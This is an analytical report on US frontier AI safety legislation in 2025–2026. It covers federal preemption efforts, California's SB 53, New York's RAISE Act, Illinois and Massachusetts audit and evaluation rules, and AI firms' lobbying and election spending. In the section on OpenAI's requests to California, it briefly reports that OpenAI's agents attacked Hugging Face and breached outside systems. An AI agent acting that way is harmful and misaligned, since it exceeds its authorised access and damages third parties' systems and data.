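Under a federal minimum standard, New York would keep its faster deadline for reporting incidents, and a company operating in both states would still have to meet it. A single federal standard would be simpler for the company, but reports of an incident in New York could arrive four days later.

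### From OpenAI's request to an executive order

In March 2025, OpenAI asked for preemption in a submission for the White House's AI action plan. It wanted relief from the 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. In return, companies would voluntarily share data with the federal government. States would have given up the power to make binding rules in exchange for cooperation that companies could end at any time.

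Republicans in Congress then tried to freeze state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The freeze would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would have replaced state laws aimed at AI with "essentially nothing".

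In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were already circulating new preemption language. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, but failed. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, noted that nobody had yet published the text and thought it might resemble the earlier freeze, which had also failed.

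Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies. It cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force until a court blocks it or Congress displaces it. The task force therefore needs an argument based on the Constitution or an existing federal law, and the order offers no such argument. The most obvious constitutional argument, that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce, is weak against SB 53 because that law never stops a release. The president also cannot attach any conditions he likes to federal grants, since Congress controls the money.

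The Justice Department is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The order also did not stop the states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which CSIS describes as a light framework that would displace existing and future state laws. Hochul signed the final RAISE amendments a week later.

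The Washington Legal Foundation concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, more than the Republicans have.

### The Great American AI Act

The first serious compromise came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year freeze, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favoured stronger oversight. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). It was 269 pages long, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos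 model had motivated her to support it.

The draft required safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, in places copying SB 53 almost word for word. It added regular checks by independent auditors. CAISI, the federal testing body, would have licensed the auditors, written rules for them and received $100 million a year. In exchange, the draft would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

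Bullock thought this was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he also thought it would do more harm than good as written. His objection starts with the phrase "specifically regulating" in the preemption clause, which appears in no existing preemption law. Some commentators read the phrase as covering only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock called preempting only those laws a very reasonable trade, because each state rule would get a federal equivalent, but he doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly.

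His best evidence is a Supreme Court case about a California law that regulated pig slaughter and banned the sale of meat from slaughterhouses that broke its rules. A preemption clause in federal law already barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses. The sales ban applied to sellers, but the Court held that it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, so federal law displaced it. California won the 2023 pork case that Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers discussed, partly because Congress had passed no such clause. A preemption clause can therefore defeat even a carefully worded state law that would otherwise survive.

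A state law might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but not mention how models are trained. If a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, a court might treat the law as regulating a finished product and let it stand. But if the company could comply only by retraining the model, the law would in effect regulate development, and the draft would probably displace it. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace several existing laws, including a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and the California training-data law that xAI has challenged.

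He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were meant as first steps, and he expected states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. The draft would have blocked many of them. Even three years could matter, because Anthropic forecast in June that powerful AI would arrive within that period.

The draft would also probably have removed smaller frontier developers' few state duties without giving them any federal ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", while the state laws apply one only to large frontier developers.

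### A narrower bill, then a federal minimum

Obernolte and Trahan answered much of this criticism in seven weeks. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, dropped the parts of the draft unrelated to frontier safety. It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect child safety laws. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a comment that Trahan's office published in *What They're Saying*.

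The bill's coverage test also improves on SB 53's. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that the bill ties coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development (Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Such a test could cover well-funded newcomers that the state laws' revenue test misses.

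Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that works on auditing AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. If Congress displaced the state laws in July 2027 and the Commerce Department took 18 months to write its rules, some duties might not apply anywhere until January 2029.

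On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum. States could keep or pass laws with stronger protections, Broadband Breakfast reported, although the full text was not yet public. This change would remove most of the risk that Bullock and AVERI described, but also most of what the industry hoped to gain, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

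In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the bill the most likely route to a federal law in 2026 but expected difficulties.

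The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Any federal bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control the House in that Congress, which should make it harder to pass a bill that overrides stricter state laws.

### What would each company accept?

Anthropic has stated the clearest condition for replacing state laws with a federal one. On 10 June 2026, it told Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). It published its own proposals for such a law that month.

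A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October showed what Anthropic might accept as rigorous. Outside evaluators would check the company's models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

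These duties go further than SB 53's, but people who want strict AI laws fiercely criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment and would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

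The most awkward criticism for Anthropic is that its draft, as Hashim reports, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it listed the lack of power to update the rules among that bill's weaknesses. Its draft would have repeated that weakness nationally and stopped New York from compensating for it.

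Anthropic's spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on company security and on models that escape control, so it was not an attempt to avoid regulation altogether. But the draft suggests that Anthropic would accept the loss of state laws in exchange for less than its June statement implied.

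OpenAI has moved further since it offered to share data voluntarily in 2025. On 2 June 2026, two days before the Great American AI Act appeared, it published a blueprint for a federal framework to govern the most capable AI systems. Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By September OpenAI wanted Congress to make national rules mandatory, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

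Lehane wrote that month that states should legislate until Congress acts. Taken literally, this means states should give way even to a weak federal law, although OpenAI has called for mandatory rules and so is unlikely to defend a law with no real requirements now.

| Organisation | When should states give way? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | When a "rigorous" federal law covers catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI | In 2025, in exchange for voluntary cooperation; in 2026, once Congress acts, preferably with mandatory rules |
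| Andreessen Horowitz | On model development, even without a federal law; states may still punish harmful uses |
| Meta | Sought preemption in 2025; no explicit condition known |
| Google | No explicit condition known |
| Microsoft | No explicit condition known |

Andreessen Horowitz's position in the table follows from its constitutional argument. If states have no right to regulate how companies develop models, they should stop whether or not Congress passes a law. Google and Microsoft are harder to classify. Both signed agreements in 2026 to let CAISI test models before release, so they accept some federal scrutiny, but those agreements are voluntary.

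### One rulebook or a risk of none

The largest estimate of the benefit of a single set of rules comes from CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener. In November 2025 he estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much he assumes state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little evidence of what preempting SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be worth, since their paperwork costs the leading developers little.

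Bullock makes a better argument for federal law, which is that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Illinois requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and developers choose and pay their auditors. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least demanding. Bullock considers xAI's safety framework bare, but California cannot make xAI improve it because it covers the required topics. New York's office has some power to make rules but has only just begun to hire. The Commerce Department has run complicated regulatory programmes for decades, and the draft would have let it set a minimum quality for frameworks.

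Federal officials already intervene without a law for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objected that Anthropic got no due process. A federal statute, unlike a state law, could set out when the government may do this and how a company can appeal. The episode helps explain why Anthropic's draft made blocking a model so difficult.

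The case for keeping the state laws is that they already exist, whereas Congress may replace them with weaker rules, or with good rules that a reluctant agency never enforces. Bullock himself noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical about AI safety. Congress has also had much more trouble than the states passing AI laws, so a bad federal law could last for years.

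Overriding state laws too early would be a worse mistake than keeping them too long. If the federal replacement fails, there may be no enforceable duty to publish a safety framework at all, whereas keeping state laws alongside a good federal one would only make developers file some duplicate reports. That favours a federal minimum, or at least AVERI's proposal to keep state rules until the federal ones work. The argument weakens as state laws become stricter and less alike, because complying with all of them would then take more than extra paperwork.

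### Backing for state law, or bargaining?

Supporting a state law often helps a company bargain over a federal one, so the two are hard to separate. Parts of SB 53 reappeared almost word for word in the Great American AI Act. A company that helped shape SB 53 therefore also helped shape the opening draft in Congress, whether or not it intended to.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is still better read as support for state law until a federal law could replace it. The company endorsed the bill before it was clear whether it would become law, argued against a freeze that would have removed state rules without replacing them, and kept asking for a substantial federal replacement. Its October draft counts against a more generous reading, because it would have ended SB 53 on terms that many of the law's supporters thought too weak.

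OpenAI's praise for the two laws in 2025 looks much more like bargaining. It praised each law only when the governor signed it, after asking the federal government to override state rules and California to accept substitutes for them. Meta's one approving sentence about SB 53 is too little to classify.

The wish for a federal law therefore explains part of the split between Anthropic and OpenAI, though both companies wanted one. In 2025 Anthropic was willing to accept a state law while it waited for a federal one, and OpenAI wanted voluntary commitments to count instead. Trahan's revised bill could show how much of that difference remains. A company that values the state laws should be able to accept a federal minimum, while one that mainly wants a single set of rules has good reason to oppose it. Neither company is known to have taken a position on the change.

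## Should later states copy these laws or go further?

Congress has not agreed on a national standard, so other states are deciding how to respond to the laws California and New York passed in 2025. OpenAI wants them to pass matching laws. Anthropic wants them to require more, because it no longer thinks transparency and self-reporting are enough. In 2026 both companies backed an Illinois law that requires yearly audits. They then disagreed on a Massachusetts proposal to have outside experts evaluate the most powerful models at least every 120 days.

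### OpenAI's case for matching laws

Under OpenAI's strategy, which it calls reverse federalism, states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said the laws should all include published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that "policy creep", in which states keep adding other provisions, would produce a patchwork. He also warned of "mission creep", in which states take on national security decisions and highly technical reviews.

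Copying has advantages. If a fourth state adopts the common text, another attorney general can act when a company breaks its own framework, and complying costs little for companies that already do so elsewhere. Companies are also less likely to fight a law they already follow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect already set a national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. CSIS saw signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks in those three laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

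The warning about technical reviews repeats Lehane's 2025 argument that some tests need federal expertise. But New York is building some expertise of its own. In November it announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will test AI systems, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

Lehane told Politico that he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress never passed a federal one. Many privacy advocates saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. If AI safety laws follow the same path, the versions states copy now could remain the national standard for years.

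Illinois also did more than copy the other two laws Lehane praised. As he noted, it added independent verification to what California and New York required. The common standard became stricter only because of that addition.

### Anthropic's case for raising the standard

Anthropic has urged states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard, and state laws have gradually become stricter. California required disclosure, New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave an office the power to write rules, and Illinois added audits.

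A strong argument for this strategy is that one strict state can give everyone more information about a model. If five states require the same yearly audit of a model, one report can satisfy all of them. When one of those states also requires three published evaluations a year, the company has to pay for three more studies, which people in all fifty states can read.

OpenAI fears a patchwork of state laws, which would arise if each of the five states required its own three evaluations a year, with different rules and different qualifications for evaluators. The company would then need fifteen evaluations, most of them repeating the others. Because this waste comes mostly from incompatible rules, a state can go further than its neighbours without causing much of it, provided that later states accept the same evaluations.

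A strict state's mistakes could also affect the whole country. If Massachusetts required a poor test, every leading developer would spend time on it, and readers elsewhere might trust a reassuring result that meant little.

Waiting to learn from Illinois would reduce that risk, but its audits don't begin until January 2028. Anthropic expects powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If that forecast is right, a state that waited for the first audit results before writing its law would probably act too late.

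### Illinois: from a liability shield to audits

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the protection applied if a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer had to have a published safety plan and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

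Oddly, the threshold meant the shield would have applied only to the worst disasters. Suppose a company carelessly, but not recklessly, released a model that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon. If the attack harmed 60 people, they or their families could still have sued the company under ordinary law, but if it harmed 200, the company would have been protected.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts do not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

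Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic preferred SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

By May both companies had endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It follows the California and New York laws closely and adds a yearly audit of whether large developers comply. It creates no private right to sue. It also protects whistleblowers more strongly than California does, with monthly updates to an employee who reports a problem.

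One clause in Illinois's SB 315 supports the stepwise strategy. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard only if that standard also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A later state could add a similar condition for any requirement it considers essential, so a weak federal standard would not replace its rules unless Congress expressly overrode them.

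OpenAI's support for the audits is the best evidence that it became more willing to accept strict rules. California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 shortly before the bill passed, so OpenAI could have asked Illinois to match California. Nathan Calvin of Encode had expected it to do so, and told Politico that OpenAI's conduct in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed with much of the industry. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this argument weak. Auditors have almost eighteen months to prepare, although some standards may still be missing when they start.

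Still, what the audits can achieve is limited by how much each company promises in its own framework.

### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluations

On 24 July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate tried to remove that limit by passing an economic development bill that included rules for frontier AI. The table compares the Illinois law with the proposal, using the amendment text in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

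| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | From January 2028 | From January 2027 |
| Developer's own risk report | Summaries published with new models | A full report at least every 180 days |
| Independent evaluation of the models | None | At least every 120 days, from January 2027 |
| What outsiders judge | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | Also how dangerous its models are |
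| Status in early December 2026 | Signed on 6 July | Stuck in talks between the two chambers |

Under the proposal, the evaluations would happen every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports this correctly. Other accounts give six months, a figure that probably comes from the 180-day deadline for the developer's own risk report.

A company must also hire an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. Together, the two deadlines could require more evaluations of a company that publishes less often. If it published reports 180 days apart, it would probably need about four evaluations a year, two prompted by the reports and two to fill the gaps. It could get by with three if it published every 120 days.

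An evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how well the company's models could automate AI research. It would also review the company's latest risk report and state any disagreements. It would get unredacted documents and access to the company's most capable models. The company could restrict note-taking and require the evaluator to work on site, but the evaluator would publish its own report.

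Under the proposal, the public would also see information that California's legislators decided to keep confidential. A company's risk report would have to cover models it uses only internally if they are materially more capable than any it has released.

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. This is Google's clearest known position on a state frontier safety bill, but its reasons are not public.

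Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, objected that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared.

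The warning about delay looks overstated. The amendment requires evaluations at fixed intervals, not before each release, so a company could launch a defensive model without waiting for one. Ryan also reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Evaluations could still cause some indirect delay, because they would take up safety staff's time and a company might hold back a model while it dealt with a critical report.

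Fowler's car comparison also leaves out who sets the standards. In a car inspection the state decides what counts as safe brakes, but in Illinois the developer largely decides what to commit to in its own framework, and the auditor checks whether it kept those commitments.

A better objection is that there may not be enough good evaluators. If eight companies were large enough to be covered, they would need at least 24 evaluations a year. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. The attorney general would have up to a year to publish standards for evaluators, so companies might have to commission several evaluations before any standards existed.

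That is a better reason to start with fewer evaluations or to publish the standards first than to require no evaluations at all. Evaluators are unlikely to become good at this work if nobody hires them.

OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators in August, asking for a requirement like the one in Illinois. On 9 September Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported "independent audits in the frontier safety legislation under consideration in Massachusetts". His statement is compatible with the reports of OpenAI's opposition, because the company accepts the bill's yearly audit but not its more frequent evaluations. A reader who saw only Lehane's post could easily think OpenAI supported the whole bill.

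The proposal may well fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. The House passed its own version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, and that version had no frontier AI rules. Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a compromise on 30 July and had not reached one by 3 December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Any bill unfinished when the session ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. The House majority leader doubts that legislators will finish everything still in negotiation, according to *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026). Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which were not in her original proposal.

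### What OpenAI asked of California

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to improve security throughout development and to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as computer break-ins.

OpenAI also wanted developers to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development got past that organisation's security and accessed, altered or destroyed its protected data. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and this rule would help close that gap. It would not replace a report to the state, because it would require notice only to the organisation attacked.

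The request counted as policy creep by the standard Lehane had set in July, since neither New York nor Illinois requires this kind of monitoring. OpenAI made it in the same month that it was telling Massachusetts legislators to stay close to the Illinois model. Lehane partly reconciled the two positions in September, when he wrote that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". But OpenAI has given no general test for deciding which additions count as progress and which as creep.

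California is not known to have added these duties to SB 53. OpenAI made its request with only ten days left in the legislative session. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. It is unclear whether those regulations will include the monitoring OpenAI wanted.

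On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four other California bills that had already passed the legislature:

| Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set criteria for independent organisations that assess AI | Signed on 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Create a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from certain work | Signed on 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Unclear |
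| AB 1864 | Make gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Unclear |

Newsom signed the two auditing bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On 30 September he announced more AI signings, including new protections for workers (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), but it is unclear whether they included the other two bills.

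The endorsements came too late to help any of the bills through the legislature, though OpenAI had signalled support for SB 1119 earlier. The auditing laws also impose few direct requirements on OpenAI. They set rules for the people who assess AI systems, but neither appears to require a frontier developer to hire an assessor.

Lehane acknowledged this distinction. He wrote that OpenAI preferred a federal requirement for technical assessments, so that one government could set common standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. He thought California could help build that system in the meantime. The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills because it feared that separate Californian standards would add to fragmentation. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about state AI laws a year earlier, so its support is a real change, although the company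 gave up little by making it.

### Changed beliefs, pressure or the same aim?

In September, Lehane gave the recent jump in AI capabilities as OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits is consistent with this. That support came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain it.

However, OpenAI's shift in Illinois was suspiciously quick. In April it still backed SB 3444, which would have reduced liability for catastrophes, and by May it had endorsed SB 315. If OpenAI had become much more worried about catastrophes, it would have had little reason to back SB 3444. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the bill more likely to pass.

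Pressure after an incident better explains the August request, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that the request could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favoured safety. But a company that had learned from an accident would also ask for rules to prevent another one, so the match fits either explanation.

There is also direct evidence that OpenAI was using state laws to pursue an old aim. Lehane told Politico that these states were always going to regulate, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. Matching state laws, he said, would in effect create the standards OpenAI had originally wanted at the federal level. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked California to harmonise its rules with other governments' standards. Its opposition to the Massachusetts proposal is consistent with that request, since the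 proposal would make one state much stricter than the rest.

OpenAI's aim therefore seems to have changed less than the terms it will accept. It still wants similar rules everywhere and federal control of technical testing, but it now accepts mandatory audits and asks for binding rules on its own research. The attack probably influenced what it asked for in August. The evidence that OpenAI changed its mind is stronger for the audits than for the liability shield it had supported weeks earlier.

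Further evidence could help decide between these explanations. Drafts of the August request from before the attack would be strong evidence that pressure did not produce it. So would a serious effort by OpenAI to get the monitoring rules through California's legislature in 2027, after public attention has faded. If Congress considered requiring independent evaluations as frequent and open as those in Massachusetts, OpenAI's support would show that it had objected only to a state requiring them, while its opposition would suggest that it disliked the evaluations themselves.

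Anthropic's support for stricter state laws needs a similar test, because it may last only until Congress offers something Anthropic prefers. In July, Anthropic praised the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts, but the federal bill it drafted by October would have overridden state rules on outside evaluation. The Massachusetts proposal would have the state's attorney general publish standards for evaluators, a power Anthropic's draft didn't give the Commerce Department.

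## Does the companies' political spending match what they say?

Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz have mostly spent money on the causes they argue for in public. OpenAI is harder to judge, because its president helped pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a law the company says it supports. Meta has spent its own money on state elections but has said little about what it wants from laws like SB 53.

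The biggest contest was a 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran and lost. AI companies, executives and investors paid for advertising both for and against him.

### Advertising against the RAISE Act

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's analysis of state disclosure records and advertising data. The group signed lobbying contracts worth over $250,000, including one for "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people, running petitions and organising on social media.

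It also spent over $100,000 on online ads about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Nearly $60,000 of this went to Google, which showed the ads more than 6 million times. Some Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. On X, the group warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in New York.

The AI Alliance ran a smaller campaign late in the year. Field estimated from Meta's advertising records that it cost between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month and may have reached more than two million people.

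State Senator Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since technology companies fought his social media bill two years earlier. But the RAISE Act's supporters also had ways to get the governor's attention. Lapowsky reported that Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, nearly as much as the American Innovators Network is known to have spent.

### Whose money is behind Leading the Future?

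A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in initial funding (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

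Andreessen Horowitz put its own money into Leading the Future, and that spending matches the firm's arguments. The group's leaders attacked the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws that they said would help China win the AI race.

Brockman gave his own money, so headlines that attribute the group's spending to OpenAI are misleading. Still, he is one of the company's most senior executives, and a law that constrains OpenAI affects his wealth. His donations are good evidence of what he wants, but weaker evidence of the company's position. Records showing whether OpenAI's policy staff helped plan the campaign would be much more informative.

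Adam Kovacevich, who founded the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. He is not a neutral observer, because his group had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The dates also complicate his account, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after Leading the Future had started. But Anthropic's earlier campaign against a federal freeze on state laws could have been a cause.

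Anthropic, by contrast, used company money. It announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation cost far more than a letter endorsing a bill, so it is harder to dismiss Anthropic's support for regulation as cheap publicity. But it does not disprove the charge of regulatory capture, since a company that wanted rules to hold back its rivals might also pay to elect people who would write them.

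### The Bores race

Leading the Future began advertising against Bores in December 2025, half a year before the primary and in the same week that Lapowsky reported Hochul's plan to replace the RAISE Act with California's wording. Lapowsky thought the early start might mean the group also wanted to influence the governor.

By May 2026, Leading the Future had spent well over $1 million against Bores, according to Politico. Its affiliate Think Big had brought the total to about $8 million by the primary on 23 June. Anthropic-linked groups and a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent about $18 million supporting Bores, according to Politico's count, reported by City & State (2026). Rogelberg put the spending in support of Bores at $19 million.

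*Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports total outside spending in the race of over $39 million, based on federal election records. The figure for the Public First network below comes from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The second and last rows are the remainders after subtracting the other sums.

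| Who paid | Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network, with money from Anthropic and others | For Bores | $13 million |
| Larsen's super PAC and any other groups for Bores | For Bores | $5–6 million |
| Leading the Future, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others | Against Bores | $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |
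| Everyone else | Various | $2–3 million |

Rogelberg's "$27 million proxy war" between Anthropic and OpenAI therefore overstates what the two companies spent. The figure seems to include Larsen's money. Without it, the two AI networks' total is about $21 million, which fits Campbell and Wuthmann's figure of more than $20 million from PACs funded by AI executives. That total also includes money from donors with no role at either company.

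Lasher, also a state assemblymember, won with 39% of the vote. Leading the Future defeated Bores, whom Anthropic's side had spent money to support, but Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation. He also told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

The result is poor evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher had Bloomberg's $10 million and the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, his former boss. Rogelberg reported that Lasher had been expected to win, though The Verge Today's *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district* (2026) cites a May poll that showed Bores level with him. Voters also had many other reasons to choose between the candidates. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, American voters ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues.

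### What can spending prove?

Political spending often doesn't reveal what a donor cared about. A donor might have opposed Bores because of the RAISE Act he had passed, the federal law he promised to write, or the example his victory would set. Kovacevich thought much of this spending was meant as a message to other politicians. On his account, Leading the Future was warning them not to regulate AI without the industry's involvement, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

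Leading the Future's spending makes more sense as an attempt to discourage stricter laws elsewhere than as a way to save money on the RAISE Act itself. In one primary, the group spent more than twice what the two laws' paperwork probably costs a leading developer in a year. It was trying to defeat the candidate behind the RAISE Act, but Hochul had already signed the law, so his defeat could not undo it.

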